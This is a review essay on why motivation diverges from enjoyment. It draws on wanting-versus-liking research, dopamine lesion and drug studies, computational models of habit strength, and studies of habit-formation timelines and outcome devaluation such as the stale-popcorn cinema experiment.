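# Habit formation and effort costs as explanations for why motivation diverges from enjoyment

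## How wanting something differs from enjoying it

People are usually motivated to do what they enjoy. Most seek out food they like and pleasant company, for example. But a person may also spend an evening on something that gives little pleasure, and put off for weeks something they would enjoy a lot. Habit is one possible reason, since repetition can make an action automatic whether or not its result is still enjoyable. Effort is another, since even a small amount of work can lead someone to choose something easier but duller.

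In 2011 the essayist Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, described browsing Reddit for half an hour while a book he was really enjoying lay in the living room, about ten seconds away. Fetching it seemed like too much work. His behaviour suggests that he preferred browsing, even though he enjoyed the book more. Alexander concluded that talk of preferences is not very useful in cases like this, because several forces act on behaviour at once and the balance between them is unstable. It helps to replace "preference" with three narrower terms.

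Wanting is the motivation to pursue or do something. Liking is the enjoyment of having or doing it. Approving is endorsing it on reflection, whether or not one wants or likes it. Alexander found an example for each of the eight combinations of the three. He likes reading non-fiction and approves of it, but can rarely bring himself to start. An example of wanting alone is a friend of his who no longer enjoys coffee or gets any lift from it, but still feels that she has to have it when she gets up. A heroin user who wishes he were not addicted wants and likes the drug but does not approve of using it.

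The grid has only plus and minus signs, so it can't show the differences in degree that matter in the book case. Alexander presumably wants the book a little, and browsing presumably isn't misery. The case is odd because he likes the book more than browsing but wants to browse more.

Economists make a version of the same distinction. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which economists infer from the person's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of the outcome itself, which is what Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. Modern economists had largely dropped Bentham's meaning, arguing that feelings can't be observed and that rational people who care about their pleasure will choose what gives them the most of it, so their choices already contain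 all the information.

The three argue against the second of these grounds by describing a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. His decision utility is the same for both, but his experienced utility is very different. The amnesiac goes wrong because he lacks a fact, whereas Alexander knows that the book is better and where it is. So ignorance can cause a gap between wanting and liking, but the gap can also occur without it.

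Decision utility corresponds roughly to wanting and experienced utility to liking. Neither corresponds to approving, though Kahneman and colleagues leave room for it. They do not endorse Bentham's view that pleasure and pain govern human action, and they apply their analysis only where someone has already made a separate value judgement that enjoyment is what matters.

### Measuring the three

For most of the field's history, researchers judged how much an animal liked something by whether it chose the thing, consumed it or worked for it. These behaviors all measure wanting. They measure liking only if wanting and liking always match, which is the assumption in question.

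The most finely graded measure of wanting is how much work an animal will do for a reward. In a progressive-ratio test, the first reward takes one or two presses of a lever, each later reward takes more, and the experimenter records when the animal gives up. O'Hara, Keyes and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Acute Dopamine Precursor Depletion*, used this method with women working for the chance to exercise. When the researchers temporarily lowered the women's production of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, the 15 healthy women gave up sooner, but the 17 who had recovered from anorexia did not.

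Researchers can also ask people how much they want an item right now. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* points out that work is a poor measure of motivation in studies that try to explain behaviour, because the measure and the outcome are then the same. Ratings avoid that problem, but they capture only what people can notice about themselves.

The plainest way to measure liking is to ask people during the experience. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study of colonoscopy patients who reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The length of the procedure varied widely and had almost no relation to the later rating (a correlation of 0.03), but the average of the discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted it well (0.67). How much people remember liking something is therefore not the same as how much they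 liked it at the time, and a choice based on memory can go against enjoyment even when nothing else interferes.

Animals cannot rate how much they like a food, so researchers infer liking from their reactions to its taste. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones on the day they are born, and rats react similarly. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren developed the taste reactivity test from these reactions. An experimenter runs a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube, films the animal, and counts tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of pleasure and gapes and headshakes as signs of disgust. Grill (2014) recalled in *Ingestive Classics* that the aim was to explain feeding effects that had resisted analysis, such as those in animals that would not approach or sample food. Because the rat does not have to act to receive the solution, the test can detect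 liking even when the rat has no desire to eat.

There is no such apparatus for measuring approval, so one asks people for a considered judgement, preferably away from the temptation. But giving that judgement takes little effort. Alexander's example is a person who tells all his friends that he will begin learning Swahili today. Saying so takes no effort and follows easily from approving, while the studying has to compete with everything else he could do. Stated goals are therefore good evidence of what people approve of, but weak evidence of what they will want when the time comes.

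### What happens when dopamine is missing

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Animals work less for food when given drugs that block dopamine. This could be because they enjoy food less, as the theory implies, or because they have stopped wanting it but still enjoy it just as much. Researchers could use the taste reactivity test to distinguish between these explanations.

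*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) reported the first such comparison after the destruction of dopamine neurons. The experimenters injected rats' brains with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that kills these neurons. The rats stopped eating, but their reactions to tastes stayed essentially the same. The remaining dopamine might have been enough to sustain those reactions, since the rats had lost only about 85% of their dopamine on average, and nobody had measured how much remained in the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain area central to reward.

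Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, set out to close it. They gave the toxin to 28 rats where the dopamine fibres leading to the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring neostriatum run close together. They selected for analysis the 12 rats that refused all food throughout the tests, up to 17 days after surgery, and kept them alive by tube feeding. When sugar water reached their mouths, these rats made as many pleasure reactions as healthy rats, and more to a strong solution than to a weak one.

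Across all 12 rats, the average dopamine loss was 90% in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens. The 98–99% loss usually cited in later accounts describes the worst-affected animals. Eight rats had lost more than 98% in the neostriatum, and only three had lost more than 99% in both areas. Those three still reacted to sugar with pleasure, which shows that pleasure does not collapse without dopamine, but three rats are too few to exclude a modest decline.

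The lesioned rats' licking probably reflected enjoyment rather than a mere reflex, because they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. Rats whose brainstem has been surgically cut off from the forebrain keep their basic taste reactions but cannot learn this. Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the lesioned rats a new sweet mixture and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three such pairings, the rats' response to the mixture shifted from pleasure towards disgust, as it did in healthy rats. Diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to normal rats, also increased the lesioned rats' pleasure reactions.

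Wanting can also increase without enjoyment. In earlier work, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats, which activates the dopamine system, among others. The rats ate avidly while the current was on but showed no extra pleasure in the food. If anything, they showed more disgust.

Berridge and Robinson call the kind of wanting that depends on dopamine "incentive salience". It is a pull toward rewards and the cues that predict them, and it later became the core of their theory of addiction. It need not be conscious. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

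### The evidence in people

No one can repeat the lesion experiment on humans, so the human evidence comes from illness and from drugs that alter dopamine temporarily. Some of it closely matches the results in rats. In *High-Dose Pimozide Does Not Block Amphetamine-Induced Euphoria in Normal Volunteers*, Brauer and de Wit (1997) combined amphetamine with pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors. According to Berridge and Robinson, the highest dose of pimozide lowered the volunteers' ratings of "want drug" but did not change their ratings of "like drug". They also describe a study in which people addicted to cocaine took pergolide, which stimulates dopamine receptors. It raised their ratings of wanting cocaine and lowered their ratings of liking the dose they had just taken. Robinson and Berridge report that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate the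 pleasantness of sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about rewards.

Other results fit less well. When people addicted to crack cocaine watched videotapes of the drug being prepared, the dopamine blocker haloperidol reduced their craving and, to a lesser extent, the "high" the tapes produced. Two larger recent trials found no change in what people said they wanted. Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, gave 131 healthy volunteers a placebo, the dopamine blocker amisulpride, or naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. The volunteers squeezed a grip sensor to improve their chances of getting chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. Those on amisulpride squeezed less hard for the milk than those on placebo (about 75 versus 80 on a scale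 tied to each person's maximum grip), but just as hard for the stroking. Their ratings of wanting and liking did not differ from the placebo group's.

In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) asked 116 people to rate how much they wanted and liked everyday items such as candles and batteries. Amisulpride again changed neither rating. Naltrexone lowered wanting slightly, from 4.9 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale, but did not change liking. In Korb's trial, naltrexone also reduced how hard people squeezed to get food. These results suggest that wanting in humans does not depend only on dopamine.

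Suppressing dopamine therefore reduces wanting and leaves liking unchanged in some studies, but this is not a general rule. Liking stays the same fairly consistently. Wanting falls more reliably when researchers measure how hard people work for a reward than when they ask people how much they want it, which is a reason to trust what people do more than what they say they want. The exact chemistry matters little for the broader point that experimenters can change wanting without changing liking, which is clear in rats, though the results in people are noisier.

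### Habit and effort

The experiments show that wanting and liking can be separated, but they don't explain Alexander's half hour on Reddit. His dopamine neurons were presumably working normally, so something in ordinary life must also be able to separate the two.

A habit is a learned link between a cue (a place, a time, an object or a preceding action) and an action. The cue can trigger the action regardless of how much the person currently values the result. Someone who has opened Reddit every evening on the same sofa may open it again just because he has sat down there. Enjoyment probably helped form the link, but the link can outlast the enjoyment. Habit also makes wanting harder to measure, because an observer who sees him open the site will record that he chose Reddit, even though he may have had very little desire for anything on it.

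A reward becomes less attractive as the work needed to get it increases, which psychologists call effort discounting. This may be why Alexander chooses the website over the book, even though he expects to enjoy the book more. Berridge and Robinson describe a maze experiment that shows a similar effect. Rats could climb a 44-centimetre barrier to reach a pile of food or walk unobstructed to a pile half the size. Normal rats climbed the barrier, while rats with mildly impaired dopamine took the smaller pile. The impaired rats still struggled over the barrier when the other arm of the maze was empty, so they were able to climb and still wanted food, but they would not make the climb just to get the extra food.

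Effort and habit can each explain why a man on his sofa opens a website instead of reading a book he would enjoy more. If the reason is the effort of fetching the book, leaving it on the armrest should be enough to get him to read it. If the reason is habit, he may still open the website, and keep doing so for some time after it has become dull. Effort and habit can also both influence him on the same evening.

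Willpower is a proposed link between habit and effort costs. The ego depletion hypothesis holds that self-control uses up a limited capacity, so a person who has spent the day resisting temptations has less left to interrupt a habit or make the effort to start something more enjoyable. If so, tiredness would strengthen both effects, and at the end of a demanding day people would be least likely to do what they enjoy most. Researchers seriously dispute whether willpower runs out this way.

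## How repetition turns an action into a default

The first time someone opens a website on the sofa after dinner, he does it for a reason, perhaps because he is bored and expects the site to amuse him. If he knew the site was down, he would do something else. Psychologists call such an action goal-directed because it depends on what the person expects to get from it and how much he wants it.

If the site does amuse him, he will probably open it again, on many evenings in the same circumstances: after dinner, on the sofa, with his phone within reach. These circumstances can become cues. In *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) describe how a person forming a habit first associates a cue, an action and a result. After enough repetitions, the association between cue and action is enough to prompt the action, and the result is no longer needed.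 Their example is eating with a fork, which takes a small child a lot of concentration but which adults can do mindlessly. Adults who often snack in the same place may also eat because they are there, without being hungry.

Once the link is strong, the cue triggers the action before the person has thought about it. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that shows this. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials, just until they knew the answers. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. When people had to respond very fast, the group with more practice pressed the old key more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the difference disappeared.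 Pressing the old key had become the first group's default, which is what a person does in a situation without further thought or effort.

In the last step, the action stops depending on its result. The man on the sofa may know that the site has become dull, but this won't change what he does unless he stops to think about it. Researchers test for this stage with outcome devaluation, in which they make the result unattractive and see whether the action continues.

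A person can start an action out of habit and then carry it out deliberately. Buyalskaya and colleagues' supplement gives the example of someone who cycles to work every morning out of habit but still has to pay attention to the road. Browsing is probably similar, since people can open a site without thinking even though reading the posts takes some thought. Opening the site may be enough to determine how they spend the evening.

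Cues can also make people want things more, which is a different effect from triggering a habit, though the same cue could do both. Alexander notices that he wants pizza much more after smelling it, although he likes it just as much either way. He never wants pizza for breakfast, though he thinks he would probably like it. The smell makes him want the pizza more, whereas a habit doesn't require him to want the result.

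### Control shifts within the striatum

The striatum is a structure deep in the forebrain that receives signals from the cortex and from dopamine neurons. In rats, goal-directed actions depend on its dorsomedial part, which is closer to the middle of the brain and works closely with the prefrontal cortex. Habits depend on the dorsolateral part, which is farther to the side.

Researchers established this mostly by damaging one part of the brain at a time. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe the standard procedure, in which rats learn to press a lever for food over as few as four daily sessions or as many as 15. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by giving the rats an injection that makes them ill after they eat it. Rats usually press less after this if their training was short, but keep pressing if it was long.

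*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews how brain damage changes this pattern. Rats with a damaged dorsolateral striatum learn the task more or less normally but never seem to form the habit. Even after long training, they press less once the food has lost its appeal. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, or to a part of the prefrontal cortex that works with it, keep pressing for unappealing food even after only moderate training.

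So each region can control the lever press without the other. The habit also doesn't erase the rat's knowledge of what the lever is for. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disabled another prefrontal area, the infralimbic cortex, in rats that had been trained for a long time. The rats went back to adjusting their pressing to the value of the food.

According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, the most influential account of the shift is that two associations compete. The association between action and result controls behaviour at first, but its influence declines as the association between cue and action grows stronger and eventually takes over. This account describes the order of events but doesn't explain what exactly gets stronger with repetition. The two main proposals differ on whether reward matters.

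### Stored values and stored actions

In the first model, the brain stores a single number for each action in each situation, an estimate of how rewarding the action will be. Call it Q. Each time the person performs the action and gets a reward r, the estimate moves part of the way towards it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the result is better than expected and negative when it is worse. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine carry this signal.

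Suppose the website used to give a reward of 10, and Q has settled at 10. Then the site becomes dull, and r drops to 0. With α = 0.1, Q falls to 9 after the first dull visit, 8.1 after the second, and 5.9 after the fifth. If the man's stored value for reading a book is 5 and he always picks the action with the higher value, he will spend seven dull evenings on the site before he switches.

Q changes only when he performs the action and experiences the result, so if a friend tells him the site has gotten worse, the stored value doesn't change. Daw and colleagues call this kind of storage caching, and they identify it with habit because the stored number doesn't indicate which reward it came from. A rat that presses a lever because of the action's stored value can't take into account that the food now makes it ill.

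*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) uses a fuller version of the rule for actions that come in sequences. It adds the immediate reward to the value of the best next action, which is reduced a little for delay. Value can then spread backwards from the amusing post to opening the site, and from there to picking up the phone.

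The second model leaves reward out. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig presented it in *Habits without values* (2019). What the brain stores is habit strength, H, which depends only on what the person did when the cue was present:

H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if he performed the action and 0 if he did something else. With α = 0.05 and H starting at 0, habit strength reaches about 0.51 after 14 repetitions and 0.90 after 45. Early repetitions matter most, since the first adds 0.05 and the 45th only about 0.005. In simulations by Miller and his co-authors, this rule reproduced the main signs of habit in animals, including continuing to perform an action after its reward has lost its value. It also produced perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choice even when doing so has no advantage.

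The two rules look almost the same, but they make opposite predictions when an action stops being enjoyable. Each dull evening on the website lowers Q because the result is poor, but raises H because the man has opened the site again. H falls only when he sits on the sofa and does something else. Fourteen evenings of reading would lower it from 0.90 to 0.44. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) notes that if habits consist of stored values, learning the new value of the result should be enough to change them.

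The two accounts also imply different reasons for a gap between wanting and liking. On the stored-value account, the man does want to open the site, but his desire is out of date because it reflects how good the site was last month. On the value-free account, he can open the site without wanting anything from it.

Separating repetition from reward is difficult in experiments because people mostly repeat what rewards them. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, designed two tasks to do this and registered their predictions in advance. In the first, they varied how rewarding the options were separately from how often people chose them during training. In the second, they told people what to choose and gave no rewards. Training lasted several days, and the more often people had chosen an option, the stronger their habit was in the final test. This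 result supports the value-free model and suggests that habits can form without external reward.

In the same experiment, Nebe and colleagues also gave participants four established laboratory tests of habit and questionnaires about their daily habits. They found no evidence that the tests measured a common tendency, and none of the tests was related to the habits people reported. The experiment shows that repetition affects later choices, but it is less clear whether the same effect explains everyday habits.

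Survey evidence suggests that reward may matter too. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people rated how automatic their behaviours were. Exercise, hand-washing and taking medication were more automatic for people who did them often, did them in a stable context, and found them rewarding. For smoking, frequency and context predicted automaticity but reward did not. If repetition alone mattered, reward should add nothing once frequency is taken into account. But people described their own behaviour at one time, and someone who does something easily may come to describe it as rewarding.

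The formula for H also doesn't predict behaviour especially well. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* used a computed habit strength to predict whether people would brush their teeth the next day. The computed strength predicted brushing better than a questionnaire did, but no better than simple summaries of how often people had brushed before. This is unsurprising because H is itself a running average of past behaviour that gives recent occasions more weight.

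### A dopamine signal for repetition

If the brain learns by something like the value-free rule, it should contain a signal that corresponds to a − H, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. The signal should be large when the action is unexpected, shrink as the action becomes routine, and not depend on reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues reported such a signal in mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Nature, 2025).

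Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of tones. They then had to go to the left or right port for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The researchers recorded dopamine in two places: the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the tail of the striatum, at its rear. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward, as the standard theory predicts. In the tail, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly responded to the outcome.

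This movement signal behaved as a − H should. It declined as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how the animals moved. It was smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. It rose again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the sound no longer predicted the movement. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect on the signal.

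To find out whether the signal causes learning, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail as mice made a choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice. The stimulation did not make them more likely to choose it on the same trial, so it seems to have strengthened the link between sound and movement for later use. It also did not make the mice prefer or avoid the place where they received it, which suggests they found it neither pleasant nor unpleasant. When mice could choose freely between ports with no sound to guide them, stimulating the tail had no effect, but stimulating the ventral striatum drew them to the port that came with it. The mice seem to have relied on dopamine in the tail to learn what to do when they heard a sound, and on dopamine in the ventral striatum to learn where the rewards were.

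Repetition can turn an action into a default only if something else first determines which action the animal repeats. Greenstreet and colleagues built a computer model with both reward-based and repetition-based learning. With only the repetition-based part, the model never learned the task, because it began by choosing left and right at random and kept doing so. It learned with only the reward-based part, and learned faster with both. In the mice, too, reward first made choices consistent, and repetition then took over. Disabling neurons in the tail of the striatum had no effect early in training. It began to affect the mice's choices consistently once they were getting more than about 65% of trials right, and the effect grew as they became experts.

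The experiments used small groups of mice, often four to ten. The mice kept receiving rewards for correct choices, so the results show more about how repetition consolidates a rewarded action than about how long the action would last without the reward. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as loud noises and puffs of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw these responses in their own mice and think separate groups of neurons may be responsible.

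Dopamine may also signal other kinds of surprise. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another. Release in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting these cues, although neither cue had any value to the rats at the time. The older view that dopamine supports learning only about reward now looks too narrow, which makes it more plausible that habits are learned from a value-free signal.

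### Why planning gives way to habit

Daw and colleagues argue that it is often best for a brain to stop checking whether an action is worth doing, because checking requires planning, and each step of planning takes time and memory and can introduce mistakes. To plan a lever press, a rat has to work out that pressing delivers food, that the food will be in the tray, and that going to the tray will allow it to eat. Looking up a stored value for the press takes one step and adds almost no error of its own.

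Stored values are inaccurate early in training, however. Planning can use each new experience immediately to evaluate every step that leads to the food, but the stored value of an early step can't improve until the later steps have acquired values. Daw and colleagues therefore proposed that the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and uses the more certain one. In their simulations, this was the planned estimate early in training and the stored value later, once the stored value had become more accurate and planning still produced small errors.

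The same rule explains two exceptions to the effect of long training. Rats that learn two different actions for two different foods keep adjusting their behavior when a food's value changes, however long they train. Their experience is spread over more possibilities, so each stored value remains uncertain. Weaker evidence suggests that going to the food tray also stays goal-directed more often than pressing the lever, because the tray is only one step from the food and going to it is easy to plan. By contrast, stored values work best in simple, repetitive and stable situations, such as that of a man with one phone, one sofa and the same free hour each evening.

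Keramati and colleagues put the emphasis on time. They assume that planning always gives the right answer but delays the action, and that the animal could have been collecting other rewards in the meantime. It should plan only when

VPI > R̄τ

The value of perfect information (VPI) is how much better the animal could expect to do if it knew an action's true value. R̄ is the average reward it has been getting per second, and τ is how many seconds planning takes. The right-hand side is the reward the animal can expect to miss while planning.

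Suppose someone's stored value is 10 for the website and 9 for the book, but he is unsure about the website, which is equally likely to be worth 7 or 13. If he thought about it and found it was worth 13, he would open it as before and gain nothing from thinking. If he found it was worth 7, he would read the book instead and gain 2. The value of thinking is the average of these gains, which is 1. If thinking takes two seconds and his average reward is 0.3 per second, he forgoes 0.6 in reward by thinking. This is less than 1, so he should think. After many more evenings, he has narrowed the website's value to between 9.5 and 10.5. Every value in that range is higher than the book's, so thinking could not change his choice. Its value is zero, and he just opens the site.

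This account predicts that animals should stop thinking when one option is clearly ahead and continue when two are close, even after long training. They should also plan less when rewards are coming quickly. Keramati and colleagues suggest that the slowly changing background level of dopamine represents the average reward, so a higher level would favour habit. To show that planning takes time, they point to an old observation that rats often stop at a maze junction and look each way before choosing. Rats do this much less once they know the maze well.

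The scheme is efficient on average but fails when the past is no longer a good guide, because the decision whether to think depends on the habit system's own uncertainty. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that this can go wrong when new information reaches only the planning system, as when someone gives a person verbal instructions. If the man reads that the site has changed for the worse, his stored estimate is no less certain than before, so under the rule he still acts without thinking.

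Both theories treat habits as stored values, and both need a mechanism to compare the two systems. Greenstreet and colleagues' model doesn't need one, because the reward-based links between situation and action fade once rewards are no longer surprising, while the links built by repetition remain and take over. This is simpler, but it gives the brain less freedom to switch back. Some evidence suggests that people do have that freedom. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, people who had practised a sequence of key presses had to respond within 600 milliseconds. The best models of their behaviour included a habit that grew stronger with repetition, and at least half of the participants adjusted its influence according to whether it helped or hindered them.

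### How long everyday habits take to form

The familiar claim that a habit takes 21 days to form comes from Maxwell Maltz's popular book *Psycho-Cybernetics*. *How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2009; in print 2010) did the most to replace that figure. The researchers asked 96 volunteers, nearly all postgraduate students, to choose a healthy behaviour and do it once a day for 84 days, each time linked to the same daily event. Typical choices were eating fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. The volunteers rated how automatic the behaviour felt on a scale from 0 to 42.

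For each person, the researchers fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

y = a − be^(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the level at which the score flattens out, b is the total rise, and c sets how fast the score rises. The median time to reach 95% of the final level was 66 days, and individuals ranged from 18 to 254 days. Exercise habits took a median of 91 days, eating habits 65 and drinking habits 59, but the groups were too small for these differences to be reliable.

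The median of 66 days describes only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, those who followed the curve well and reached a reasonable score, so it shouldn't be taken as the time an average person needs to form a habit. The others had mostly performed the behaviour less often, and some were still improving when the study ended. The study lasted 84 days, so any time longer than that, including the 254 days, is a projection from the curve. A behaviour can also be fairly automatic well before it reaches 95% of its maximum automaticity.

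The curve has the same shape as the one the value-free rule produces. The median value of c, 0.042, corresponds to an α of about 0.04 per day, close to the 0.05 in the example above. This match doesn't favour the value-free model, because a stored value also rises quickly and levels off when the reward stays constant. Reward may still have played a role even though the volunteers received none for each repetition, because they had picked behaviours they wanted to do, which Lally and colleagues assumed were rewarding in themselves.

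Missing a single day made little difference. Across 140 such lapses, the automaticity score fell by an average of 0.29 points and generally recovered after the next repetition. The value-free rule produces a similar result for a half-formed habit, with H falling from 0.51 to 0.49 after a missed day and recovering after one repetition. Longer gaps may matter more. Lally and colleagues cite a study of exercise in which people who missed a whole week were less likely to continue.

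*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants, but only four, including Lally's, reported how long the habits took to form. A study of healthy eating found a median of 59 days, with a range from 4 to 335, although only 23% of its participants reached the threshold for a habit. In another study, people estimated afterwards that they had needed an average of 91 days. Daily stretching took an average of 106 days to become a habit when done in the morning and 154 when done in the evening. Singh and colleagues conclude that health habits typically take two to five months to form. That is a fair reading of the four studies, but it is imprecise because they measured different things. Singh and colleagues also rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

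All of these figures depend on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, which may not be accurate. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's reports of their digital media use correlated only moderately (0.38) with logs of it. Their own paper, *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023), avoids this problem by using records, with more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of hand-washing in hospitals. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What machine learning reveals about forming a healthy habit*, the data covered over 60,000 gym members and 5,200 health care workers at 30 hospitals.

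The researchers trained a statistical model for each person to predict the behaviour from its context, such as the day of the week. They counted a habit as formed when the behaviour's predictability had roughly levelled off. Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* reports that, on this measure, the gym habit took an average of about six months to form and hand-washing a few weeks. The contexts that predicted behaviour differed between people. The New Daily's *How long to establish a new habit* (2023) reports that the time since the last visit was an important predictor for 76% of gym members and the day of the week for 69%, while the time of day had no effect.

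Predictability is objective, but it isn't the same as automaticity. Someone who goes to the gym on Mondays because that is when he has a babysitter will look very predictable, even if he has to talk himself into going every week. The hospital workers in the hand-washing study had already been washing their hands for years when they received the badges that recorded it and the data began. Medical Xpress' *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* (2023) quotes Buyalskaya as saying that the team treated the badges as a "shock" after which people might have to rebuild the habit. If many of them kept the old habit, the estimate of a few weeks may be too short for someone learning it from scratch.

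The comparison also depends on whether one counts days or repetitions. Two gym visits a week for six months is about 50 visits. Health care workers enter and leave patients' rooms many times in a shift, so a few weeks probably gave them hundreds of chances to wash their hands. Hand-washing became predictable in fewer days but may have taken more repetitions, even though it is the simpler action. If so, a single learning rate for all habits can't explain the difference.

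None of these studies measured how long unintended habits take to form. Singh and colleagues excluded studies of giving up unwanted behaviour, and participants in the timing studies were trying to take up a healthy behaviour. Singh and colleagues say that simple behaviours with clear cues and immediate rewards are easier to make automatic. Opening a website takes almost no effort, gives an immediate reward, and can happen many times a day, so a browsing habit could plausibly form much faster than a habit of running before dinner.

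## Experiments on whether habits persist without enjoyment

Someone who does the same thing every evening may do it out of habit or because they enjoy it. Outcome devaluation can distinguish these explanations by removing the enjoyment while leaving the cue in place. The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test with rats in the early 1980s.

Only their rats with long training kept pressing a lever for food that they had come to associate with illness. Some later researchers instead let the rats eat their fill of the food. Pressing produced no food during the test. If it had, a rat might have stopped because it learned something new about pressing. Without food, an immediate drop in pressing has to come from what the rat already knows.

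*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that a change in the food's value should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces the food and can judge the food by its own current needs. Pressing less therefore shows that the rat is using this knowledge. Continued pressing is harder to interpret, because the rat may have a habit, but it would also keep pressing if the food had not lost its appeal or if it had never learned what the lever delivered. Researchers can check the food's appeal by offering it to the rat. In people, these other explanations have been much harder to rule out.

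Long training does not always have this effect, even in rats. The effect appears sooner when rewards become available at intervals than when they depend on the number of presses, and it did not appear in some recent rodent experiments.

### Popcorn in a cinema

In 2011, David Neal, Wendy Wood and two colleagues published a version of the test that used a habit people already had. They recruited 98 people at a campus cinema just before a film, telling them the study was about personality and taste in films. Everyone received a bottle of water and a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, then watched 15 minutes of trailers. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn in a campus meeting room while watching music videos. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after. Afterward, participants rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, which the researchers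 used to measure habit strength.

People disliked the stale popcorn whether or not they had a strong habit. They rated it 2.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. The fresh popcorn was not very popular either, with an average of 3.6.

In the cinema, people with weak habits ate 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale, and people with moderate habits ate 20 points less. People with strong habits ate about 63% of the box on average, and the difference between stale and fresh was only 10 points, which was not statistically significant. In the meeting room, people with equally strong cinema habits ate 23 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Neal and his colleagues concluded that the cinema acted as a cue that led people with strong habits to eat with little regard for taste, whereas without that cue they ate according to what they liked.

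A second experiment, with 89 people, took place entirely in the cinema and varied which hand people ate with. Participants had to hold the popcorn box by its handle with an assigned hand and eat with the other. When people with strong habits ate with their usual hand, they ate slightly more of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, though this difference was not significant. With the other hand, they ate 13 points less of the stale popcorn, which just missed significance (p = .063). The unfamiliar movement may have stopped them from eating automatically. People with weak habits instead ate less of the stale popcorn with their usual hand but the same amount of both kinds with the other, possibly because they were eating so little that there was no room for a drop.

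The study is the most vivid evidence that people will continue to do something they don't enjoy, but its statistical support is fragile. The main prediction was that habit, freshness and setting (or hand) would interact. This interaction had p = .043 in the first experiment and p = .029 in the second, both fairly close to the conventional limit of .05. Adjusting for how much each person liked the popcorn raised the values to .07 and .13. Some weakening is expected, because staleness presumably affects eating mainly by making people like the popcorn less, so adjusting for liking removes part of the effect under study.

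A non-significant difference also does not show that people with strong habits ate equal amounts of stale and fresh popcorn. The 10-point difference in the cinema has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the true difference could be anything from 23 points less stale popcorn to 4 points more. A difference of 23 points would be about the same as the effect in the meeting room.

If habit makes people ignore how much they like something, liking should also be a weaker predictor of how much people with strong habits eat. The researchers tested this in both experiments and found that people who liked their popcorn more ate more of it, and that this relationship was about equally strong at every level of habit. The test was not ideal because it combined the conditions where habit should matter with those where it should not, but the results don't support the habit explanation.

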